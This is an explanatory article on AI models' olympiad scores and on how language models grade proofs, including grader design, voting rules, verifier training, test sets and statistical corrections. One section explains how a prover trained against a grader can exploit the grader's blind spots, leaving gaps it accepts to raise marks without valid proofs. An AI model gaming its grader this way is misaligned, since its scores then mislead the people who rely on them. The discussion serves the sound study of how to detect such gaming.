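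| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | 35 | Former IMO medallists | The same | Nothing at the time of the announcement |
| Huawei's Celia, 2026 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports | Problems released after the students' exam, time limit, no human help | No public statement reported |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, 2026 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company | The same | No public statement reported |
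| Four models tested by an investor, 2026 | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude | A private test | Nothing |

The two 2025 scores are equal, but the evidence for Google's was stronger. Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores* reports that the IMO had certified Google's score, while OpenAI's was still awaiting confirmation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, criticised OpenAI for announcing its result before any official validation. The former medallists who marked OpenAI's proofs were qualified and may well have been right, but they were not the IMO's coordinators, so their mark can't show that the official markers would have given full points to all five solutions.

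Even Google's certificate has limits. According to Particle.news' *Google and OpenAI claim unofficial gold at math olympiad prompting benchmarking debate*, the organisers stressed that they did not formally endorse the AI results, which were unofficial. Dolinar also said that a correct proof is valid whoever writes it, but that the contest is not an AI benchmark. These reports are compatible if the IMO confirmed the marks without treating the model as a contestant. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* draws a similar distinction, calling what the companies used a "computerized approximation of the exam".

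In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu claimed perfect scores at the IMO, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human intervention and the IMO organisers had marked its solutions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that nobody could give hints, edit answers or choose among several solutions.

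These conditions are stricter than any reported in 2025, but the public knows of them mainly from the companies, and none of these news reports quotes an organiser. Asharq Al-Awsat also notes that neither company published enough detail for an independent comparison of computing resources or numbers of attempts. Even if people may not choose between solutions, a system can still do so itself, as the Nemotron system did at the same Olympiad.

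Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported perfect scores in his own test for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul reports that AI agents based on Claude marked those solutions, and that much of the international press treated all six perfect scores as equivalent. Anthropic makes Claude, so its technology produced both the solutions and the marks for its own model.

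## Using a language model to grade proofs

The AI agents that marked Das's private test are model graders. Building a model grader means choosing a language model, the material it is given besides the problem and the proof, its instructions, the form of its verdict, and a way to combine several verdicts. The choice of model usually matters most, but the same model can give the same proof 1 point or 7 depending on the other material.

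### What to show the grader

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* compares the options on ProofBench, a collection of 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts marked every proof out of seven. Six models then marked the proofs, each with four different sets of material, and the team measured how many points their marks were from the experts' on average:

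| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model, and helped more than the reference solution did. Once a grader had the scheme, adding the reference solution improved only o3. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a reference solution to a marking scheme made graders slightly worse, though it compared their marks with another model's.

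Without a reference solution or a grading scheme, graders score bad proofs too high. o3 overscored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It gave full marks to one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem. When it had both the solution and the scheme, it gave the same proof only 1 point, because it then detected that a key inequality fails for some values. The overscoring was worst on problems that o3 couldn't solve itself, where it had no way to determine how much of the work remained.

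The table probably overstates the benefit of the marking schemes, because the experts and the graders used the same ones, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the team gave o3 a new scheme generated with the same model and prompt, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. Part of the benefit therefore comes from using the same scheme as the experts, which someone grading new problems can't count on.

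### When a reference solution misleads

A reference solution can make a grader reject a valid proof that uses another method. For example, the sum-of-squares proof that 24 divides n³ − n for every odd n could earn almost no points under a scheme that awards them for divisibility by 3 and by 8.

The opposite mistake is to accept a proof that only resembles a correct one. Suppose another proof has the headings "Divisibility by 3" and "Divisibility by 8", but the reason given for 8 dividing (n − 1)(n + 1) is that both factors are even. Two even factors guarantee only divisibility by 4. But the proof covers every item in the scheme, in order, so a grader that compares outlines will give it seven points.

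ProofGrader, the best grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, uses o3 with the reference solution and the marking scheme. It gave 10.8% of proofs at least two points too many and 12.2% at least two too few. When it was too generous, it often rewarded solutions that followed the structure of the scheme but whose central claim was false. The schemes may have contributed to this, since experts who reviewed early versions complained that many gave credit merely for stating a lemma.

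Instructions can reduce one of these errors, but they often increase the other. The team told graders either to follow the scheme literally or to give equal credit for equivalent steps in a different method. o3 did better with the flexible instruction (an average error of 0.96, against 1.10). Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the literal one, which reduced their tendency to give too much credit. Qu and colleagues also got their best results from a small grader with a strict prompt. Someone who can afford only a weaker grader may therefore have to accept that it will undervalue some unexpected methods.

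### What the grader returns

A grader can return pass or fail, or a mark out of seven. It usually also has to list the errors it found, which a person can then check.

Marks are more useful than pass/fail verdicts for choosing among several proofs. In one experiment, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and different graders picked the best. Experts gave an average of 2.48 points to the proofs picked by a simple pass/fail grader and 4.14 to those picked by ProofGrader. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Not all of ProofGrader's gain comes from its finer scale, because it also had a marking scheme and five runs. But the scale did matter in an example from a poster for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Experts marked a 2025 IMO solution 6 out of 7, but a strict pass/fail grader failed it for small errors, so it ranked no higher than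 a worthless attempt.

### Checking steps or the whole proof

A grader can read a proof as a whole or check it one step at a time. Checking each step forces the model to examine every inference, but the chance of a wrong objection grows with the number of steps. If a grader wrongly objects to 1% of valid steps, and its errors are independent, a valid proof of 50 steps passes with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Checking step by step can also miss a fault that isn't in any single step, such as a missing case.

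Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models with three prompts, without reference solutions. With the prompt that required a strict check of every step, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many valid ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of valid proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected) fell by 27%. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model working step by step overlooks later parts of a proof that resolve an apparent inconsistency.

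A strict prompt is more attractive when valid proofs are rare. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the same strict prompt with a Qwen model on a difficult set containing few valid proofs. Of the proofs the model passed under the strict prompt, 58% were valid, compared with 23% under a more balanced prompt and 18% under a lenient one. The strict prompt rejected 13% of the valid proofs, while the others rejected almost none. Splitting each proof into steps, judging the steps separately and combining the verdicts didn't improve the results.

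A grader that reads the whole proof may still weigh its parts badly. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, then started again and gave a valid argument. A human marker would grade only the final argument, but ProofGrader also penalised the abandoned start.

### Majority and unanimous votes

Combining marks from several runs reduces the effect of a grader's random errors. ProofGrader runs o3 five times and takes the median mark, which lowers the average error from 0.98 for a typical run to 0.93. A second stage, in which a model first lists errors and then assigns a mark, improved o4-mini's grading but worsened o3's.

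For pass/fail verdicts, the usual choice is between a majority, where more than half of the graders must pass a proof, and unanimity, where all of them must. Suppose that three graders each pass an invalid proof 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%,

and the chance that at least two do is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%.

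But if all three graders miss the same faults, they pass the same 20% of invalid proofs, and requiring unanimity is no better than using a single grader. The share of invalid proofs that all three pass can be anywhere up to 20%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

Requiring a unanimous vote also rejects more valid proofs than requiring a majority. If each of three graders independently passes 90% of valid proofs, a majority vote passes 97% of them and a unanimous vote passes only 73%.

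Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared the two rules on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 AI-written proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems. Each proof comes with a reference solution and an expert's mark, and Grayzel counted 6 or 7 points as a pass. These counts follow from the published rates for three inexpensive open models:

| Grader or rule | Passed, of 659 proofs that experts failed | Passed, of 341 proofs that experts passed |
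|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 277 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 303 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 325 |
| Majority of the three | 107 | 311 |
| All three | 45 | 265 |

If the three models made independent errors, they would all have passed about 3 of the 659 failed proofs. In fact, all three passed 45, out of the 63 that the DeepSeek model wrongly passed. Some of these may have been borderline proofs, or proofs that the expert marked too harshly, so shared blind spots may not explain all of the overlap. Still, the calculation for independent errors can greatly underestimate how often all three models pass the same failed proof.

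Grayzel recommends requiring unanimity when avoiding false positives matters more, and a majority when keeping valid proofs matters more. Unanimity was also the most consistent rule over four repeated runs, but experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed under it.

### Cheap graders and expensive ones

Grayzel also compared the three open models with two leading commercial ones on a sample of 200 proofs. All of them saw the reference solution but no problem-specific marking scheme:

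| Grader | Agreement with experts on pass or fail | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three open models | 85.5% | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

GPT-OSS-120B graded the proofs for about a hundredth of what Claude Opus 4.7 cost, at May 2026 prices. The differences among the top five rows are too small to rank them. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%. The commercial models were still better at ranking proofs by quality, so they may be worth the higher price when a grader has to give partial credit.

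The cheap models' success here comes partly from the reference solution. Naik and colleagues didn't provide one, and found that small open models trailed the leading ones by up to about 10 percentage points in balanced accuracy and were less consistent when they judged the same proof three times. The small models mostly erred by accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated the faulty argument and approved it, and sometimes they supplied a missing justification themselves and credited the proof with it.

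One remedy uses that last habit by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial. Naik and colleagues combined specialised prompts of this kind with a general one across 12 calls, and accepted a proof if at least 8 calls passed it. On one test set, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the same as much larger models. At Grayzel's price for GPT-OSS-120B, 12 calls would cost roughly two cents, less than a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

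Using more graders doesn't always help, however. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging the scores of different models rarely beat the best single model, and Grayzel's majority vote did no better than the best single grader in the vote. Combining verdicts seems to work best when the prompts or models catch different faults, and adding a weak grader to a strong one can make the combined verdict less accurate than the strong grader's alone.

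### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a grader and a prover

The graders compared so far are general-purpose models with suitable instructions. Shao and colleagues trained a grader specifically for proofs. Their verifier receives no reference solution or marking scheme, so it can also be used on unsolved problems. It scores a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Citing a published result earns no credit unless the solution also proves it. This rule discourages invented citations, but it is stricter than human markers usually are.

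The training has three parts:

1. **The verifier.** It lists the faults in a proof and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts'. If the experts gave 0, a score of 0.5 earns half the reward and a score of 1 earns nothing.
2. **The check on the faults.** To discourage invented faults, experts rated some of the verifier's reports, and another model learned to give similar ratings. The verifier's reward is then multiplied by this rating, so a report full of invented faults earns little or nothing. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.
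3. **The prover.** It writes a proof, followed by a report on its own proof in the same format as the verifier's. The verifier scores the proof and also rates the report.

The prover's reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (agreement between the two scores) × (rating of the report),

where the agreement is 1 minus the distance between the prover's score for itself and the verifier's score. Suppose that the verifier gives a proof 0. If the prover claimed a perfect score, the agreement is 0 and so is the reward. If it admitted that the proof fails and described the faults accurately, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate report earns 1. The prover therefore has a reason to look for its own errors and fix them, and to admit those it can't fix.

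As the prover improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training examples. To make these, Shao and colleagues generate many verifier reports on each new proof and check the reported faults several times. If the checks confirm enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm none of the reported faults, it gets a 1. The team sends unclear cases to experts or discards them.

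For the hardest contest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It rewrites the best proofs using the reported faults, and repeats this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs and found that the system had fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three contests, including five of the six from the 2025 IMO. The proofs for the solved problems had passed all 64 checks.

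That is good evidence that the method can produce valid proofs. But the same model writes and checks all the proofs in this search, so 64 passes are not 64 independent checks. Repeating the check 64 times will almost certainly catch a fault that the model misses half the time, but not one that it always misses. The comparison in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence, because the team's own verifier graded the proofs.

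### QED-Nano and rewards from a marking scheme

Qu and colleagues applied similar ideas to QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. QED-Nano first learned to imitate several thousand of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then practised on olympiad problems for which Gemini 3 Pro had written marking schemes. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, marked each attempt out of seven, with the mark used as the reward. The team chose GPT-OSS-20B because it was fast and nearly as accurate as larger graders. A further stage of training taught QED-Nano to continue from summaries of its earlier work.

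Training with these rewards gave mixed results. The score rose from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench problems, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench, another set of olympiad problems. Gemini 3 Pro marked both sets, and the training grader's prompt came from ProofBench, so some of the larger gain could come from the model learning what that type of prompt rewards. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the score also rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on final-answer problems, which an answer key can mark and which the team hadn't trained the model on.

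QED-Nano scored 62.6% on ProofBench and 56.9% on IMO-ProofBench, using about 2 million tokens per problem. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.7% and 58.7%, but it graded its own proofs, which can inflate scores. On ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average, although o3 graded its own slightly too low.

### Why training finds the grader's blind spots

Training makes whatever the grader rewards more common, whether or not it is valid. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and 10 are valid. A grader that passes 90% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones will reward 9 valid attempts and 99 invalid ones, so 92% of the rewarded attempts are invalid. If the grader's errors are random, those 99 have little in common and mostly add noise to the training. But if the grader always accepts a certain kind of gap, the model can learn to leave that kind of gap whenever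 it is stuck, which raises its marks without making its proofs valid.

This has already happened with simpler graders, such as the answer checker that Huang and colleagues trained. For proofs, most of the evidence is indirect. One worrying sign is that graders respond to features unrelated to validity. On proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus*, Mahdavi and colleagues tested a rule that fails any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle", passes any other that contains a line of three hyphens, and fails the rest. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the valid proofs, often separate sections with hyphens.

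The same team trained a Qwen model to reproduce human verdicts on proofs. Training raised the share of valid proofs among those the model passed from 23% to 54% on the difult test set. On solutions to final-answer problems, half of which had the right answer, the share with the right answer among those it passed went from 60.4% to 62.6%, a change within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to recognise a poor style of proof, such as missing justifications, without getting better at checking the mathematics. A prover trained against such a grader could raise its score by improving its style alone.

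Using a grader to select among proofs also favors proofs that fool it, though on a smaller scale than training does, because each extra candidate is another chance to find one. In the experiment with 16 proofs per problem, some methods that selected proofs by comparing them in pairs began to choose worse ones as the number of candidates grew. ProofGrader's choices kept improving up to 16 candidates, but training involves far more attempts.

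To check for this problem, an experienced evaluator on Qu and colleagues' team read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear evidence that the model was exploiting the grader. The proofs were well structured and explicit, whereas the original model's were often circular. The evaluator mostly agreed with the automatic marks, except on one geometry solution that relied on heavy calculation and contained an algebraic error. But those marks came from Gemini 3 Pro, and QED-Nano had trained against GPT-OSS-20B. If QED-Nano had learned to exploit a weakness that only GPT-OSS-20B has, Gemini would have marked those proofs down, and Gemini's agreement with the evaluator would not have revealed the problem. To detect it, experts would need to mark proofs that GPT-OSS-20B passed early and late in training and see whether the share of invalid ones had grown.

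## Testing a proof grader before relying on it

Running a model grader on proofs that experts have already marked shows how far to trust it. The result holds only for that model, prompt and supporting material, so the grader needs a new test if the prompt changes or the reference solution is removed.

### Building a labelled set

A grader can be good at rejecting nonsense and still miss a single bad step in a polished proof. A useful test set therefore includes several kinds of proof:

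- valid proofs, some by the expected method and some by others
- nearly valid proofs, which experts would mark 5 or 6 out of 7
- proofs that reach the correct conclusion after a planted error
- plainly wrong or unfinished attempts
- unedited proofs by the models whose work the grader will mark

A tester can plant an error by changing only one step of a valid proof so that the step no longer follows. For example, in the proof that 6 divides n³ − n, the tester could change "consecutive" to "different" in the step "one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3". The altered claim is false for 1, 2 and 4, but the theorem is still true.

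It helps to keep both the correct and the flawed version of each proof in the test set. The two versions have the same length, layout and vocabulary, so a grader that relies on such features will give them the same mark. Mahdavi and colleagues' rule about triangles and hyphens, which graded 65% of ordinary proofs correctly, would grade exactly half of these correctly.

When an error is planted, the tester also knows which step the grader should object to. Naik and colleagues compared the errors that two small graders reported in 140 flawed proofs with another model's notes on what was wrong with each proof. About 15% of the reported errors did not match the notes. Some of these may have been other real errors, but rejecting a bad proof for an imaginary reason is not evidence that a grader can find the real error.

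### Error rates, bias and kappa

Suppose that an expert and a grader mark eight proofs out of seven points:

| Proof | Expert | Grader | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, expected method | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Valid, unusual method | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Valid except for one skipped easy step | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Right outline, one lemma unproved | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Planted error in the key step | 2 | 6 | 16 |
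| Planted error at the start | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Plainly wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plainly wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 6 points is a pass, the expert passes three proofs and the grader fails one of them, a false-negative rate of 33%. The expert fails five and the grader passes two of those, a false-positive rate of 40%. These two rates are more informative than overall accuracy, which depends on how many of the proofs deserve to pass. In Grayzel's sample, a grader that failed every proof would have been right 71.5% of the time.

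The *bias* is the average of the grader's mark minus the expert's. Here the grader gave 34 points in total and the expert 27, so the bias is 7/8, or about +0.9 points. Marks that are too high can cancel marks that are too low, so a grader with zero bias can still be inaccurate.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* measures agreement on the whole scale:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks for the same proof) / (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random).

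The top of the fraction is 35/8, or about 4.4. The bottom is the average squared difference over all 64 ways of pairing one of the expert's eight marks with one of the grader's eight, which is about 15.2. Kappa is therefore 1 − 4.4/15.2, or 0.71. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random marks give about 0. Because the differences are squared, one error of four points counts as much as sixteen errors of one point.

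Ospanov and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.70 as an acceptable minimum for automated scoring in general education. The grader in the table reaches 0.70 even though it passes two of the five invalid proofs, so kappa can't replace the error rates.

Kappa also depends on how spread out the marks are. In one of the team's checks, two experts never differed by more than a point, and kappa was 0.78. In another, they differed by more than a point on 15% of the solutions, but kappa was 0.76. This is probably because the marks in the first check were closer together, so even randomly paired marks would have differed little. Kappas from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

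### Planted errors in olympiad proofs

The 0.76 comes from the team's main test, which uses the 48 altered solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Ospanov and colleagues drew a target mark at random for each solution and chose errors to match it. The set contains 71 planted errors: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual mistakes, and the rest calculation slips and incomplete justifications.

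The team tested 20 models, most of them both with a reference solution and marking scheme and with neither. These are the results for seven of them, using the average of 16 marks for each solution:

| Grader | Kappa with both | Bias with both | Kappa with neither | Bias with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
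| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

No model reached 0.70 with the extra material, and none exceeded 0.53 without it.

The extra material lowered kappa for GPT-5 mini, Kimi-K2.5 and the small model Qwen3-8B, even though marking schemes had made every grader more accurate on ProofBench. Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to weaker graders ticking off the items in a scheme without checking whether the steps are valid. On one solution that deserved 0, Kimi-K2.5 averaged 0.7 points without the scheme and gave 7 points in all 16 attempts with it. A solution with planted errors keeps the outline of a correct proof, so it probably exposes this failure better than a model's own failed attempts.

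The test has important limits. All 48 solutions come from six problems, so a model that misunderstands one problem may mismark every solution to it. With so few problems, the difference between 0.69 and the experts' 0.76 could easily be due to chance. The problems had also been public since 2025, so some models may have seen solutions in training.

The newest OpenAI and Google models in the test are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The test does not include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5. The team left out Claude Opus 4.6 because it had generated their second test set. Newer models may well grade better, because they can solve many more olympiad problems themselves.

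That second set contains 200 solutions in which Claude Opus 4.6 inserted errors, then criticised and revised its own work. Experts marked a sample of 50, and their marks were within one point of the intended mark for 83% of the solutions. Enlarging a test set this way takes little effort, but the errors seem easier to catch, as graders' kappas averaged 0.07 higher than on the handmade set.

The team also used these solutions to train the small model Qwen3.5-9B as a grader. Its kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35, but only to 0.23 when they removed the 2025 USA Olympiad from the training examples. The smaller training set might explain part of the difference. Still, anyone testing a grader should use problems that played no part in training it or tuning its prompt.

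### Arguing for every possible mark

Gemini 3 Pro's 16 marks agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 solutions, so a vote among them changed little. Ospanov and colleagues therefore built MABGrader, which makes a model argue for every possible mark before it settles on one:

1. The model writes eight separate arguments, each making the best case for one mark from 0 to 7.
2. The same model, now acting as a judge, rates each argument once for fairness. The program converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1.
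3. The program chooses which argument to have rated again, and repeats this until there are 16 ratings in all.

At each round t, it chooses the argument with the highest value of

average rating + c√(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of ratings the argument has had. The first term favours arguments that have done well, and the second favours those with few ratings. The constant c, which the team set to 0.25, controls the balance. This is a *multi-armed bandit* method, named after the problem of a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts.

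One solution that deserved 0 was for a problem about sharing a circle of cupcakes. The planted error is in the definition of a graph, which links people to single cupcakes instead of segments of the circle. Gemini 3 Pro deducted points for the definition but gave full credit for the later steps that depend on it, and its most common mark was 6. Under MABGrader, the argument for 0 was that applying a valid theorem to the wrong graph proves nothing, and the program chose 0.

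Compared with a majority vote of 16 runs using ProofGrader's prompt, MABGrader raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi-K2.5. Kappa stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both methods received the reference solution and marking scheme. The published gain of 26.4% is the average of the four relative changes, one of which is zero. None of the four models reached 0.70.

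Part of the gain may come from strictness. With 16 ratings for eight arguments, ties are likely. The paper's main text says that the program breaks ties at random, but its appendix says that the lower mark wins. In one of its examples, the judge fully approved the arguments for both 7 and 5, and the expert's mark was 5. With this method, Qwen3.5-27B's bias went from +1.89 to −0.98, so its marking changed from generous to harsh.

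MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, because both the arguments and the ratings refer to them. It therefore can't be used to grade proofs of new theorems.

### Finding the first wrong step

Planted errors are easy to control, but they may differ from the errors models make on their own. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses errors from solutions that models wrote. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, and annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled each of the 1,860 steps as correct or wrong. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier one. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

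The team then tested 29 graders. One task was to decide whether a whole solution was correct. Another was to name the first wrong step, or report that there was none. The table gives the balanced accuracy of five graders on each task:

| Grader | Judging the whole solution | Finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 64.0% |
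| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.0% | 49.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at judging whole solutions than at locating errors, so it probably rejected some incorrect solutions for the wrong reason. Requiring a grader to name the exact step is a strict test, though, because an error can begin in one step and become visible in the next.

Balanced accuracy can also hide a useless grader. Llama-3.3-70B's 49.4% looks like coin-flipping, but Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of a grader's success rates on correct solutions (a) and flawed ones (b). This mean, 2ab/(a + b), is low if either rate is low, and for Llama it is 2.5%. The two figures imply that Llama accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones. Weak graders generally failed this way, marking nearly every step as correct.

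The wording of the task also affects the result. When the team asked the models to judge every step and took the first step marked wrong as the answer, the harmonic mean rose from 52.5% to 62.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 45.2% to 33.6% for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B.

A proof may have several independent errors, and an author needs to know about all of them to repair it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) therefore measures the share of proofs in which a grader finds every labelled error. The paper's method, which rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one, matched the baseline on Hard2Verify by this measure and beat it on ArxivMathGradingBench.

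### Correcting a score for grading errors

Anyone who knows a grader's error rates can use them to correct a system's score. Let v be the true share of valid proofs, s the share of valid proofs that the grader passes, and f the share of invalid proofs that it passes. The overall pass rate is then

P = sv + f(1 − v),

and solving for v gives

v = (P − f) / (s − f).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

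Suppose a grader passes 95% of valid proofs and 20% of invalid ones, and passes 40% of a system's proofs. Then v, the share of the system's proofs that are valid, is (0.40 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or about 27%. Out of 1,000 proofs, about 267 are valid and 733 are invalid. The grader passes about 253 of the valid proofs and 147 of the invalid ones, so about 63% of the 400 it passes are valid. The correction doesn't show which of those 400 are invalid.

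This grader's uncorrected score is too high when fewer than 80% of the proofs are valid and too low when more than 80% are. For example, a system with 90% valid proofs would score 87.5%.

The correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If the grader passed 80% of invalid proofs, the formula would divide by 0.15, and an error of one percentage point in the pass rate would change the result by almost seven points. A clearly negative result means the error rates don't fit the system being scored.

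### How many proofs to check by hand

The error rates are themselves estimates, so the corrected score needs an interval. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − v)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + v² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of proofs the grader has marked for the system, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of invalid and valid proofs in the hand-checked set. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this in each direction.

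In the example, testing the grader on 100 invalid and 100 valid proofs gives an estimate of 27% ± 8 points, even if n is so large that the first term is negligible. Narrowing the margin to ± 5 points takes about 490 proofs, half of each kind. Most of the uncertainty comes from f, because most of the system's proofs are invalid. A rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues gives a ratio of about three invalid proofs to one valid proof here, which reduces the total to about 350.

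It may be better to skip the correction and have experts mark a random sample of the system's own proofs. In the example, 200 such proofs give a margin of error of ± 6 points without any grader. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and found none accurate enough for corrected scores to beat the same number of human labels.

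An *audit* combines the two. Experts mark a random sample of the system's own proofs, and the proofs that the grader passed are counted separately from those it failed. Suppose that the sample has 80 passed proofs, of which 51 are valid, and 120 failed ones, of which 3 are valid. If the grader passed 40% of all the system's proofs, the estimate is

0.4 × 51/80 + 0.6 × 3/120 = 27%.

For the grader in the example, and assuming that it has marked a very large number of proofs, the three methods give these approximate 95% intervals:

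| Proofs checked by hand | Correction from error rates, half valid and half invalid | Experts' marks alone | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 16 points | ± 12 | ± 9 |
| 100 | ± 11 | ± 9 | ± 6 |
| 200 | ± 8 | ± 6 | ± 5 |
| 500 | ± 5 | ± 4 | ± 3 |

An audit has to use a random sample of proofs from the system being scored. A test set with a fixed share of planted errors is unsuitable because its share of valid proofs is artificial. It can still supply the error rates for the correction formula, which doesn't depend on that share.

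Someone who only wants to know whether they can trust the proofs a grader passes can audit those alone. If experts check 60 randomly chosen passed proofs and find them all valid, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the passed proofs are invalid.

All these intervals are too narrow if many of the proofs answer the same few problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction formula and handles a similar difficulty in reviews of 82 scientific papers. It draws 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the corrected score from all the data for those papers. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For proofs, the same procedure would draw problems at random and include all the proofs for each one.

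### Error rates for a different model's proofs

The correction formula assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the system's proofs as on the test set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models depends on this assumption.

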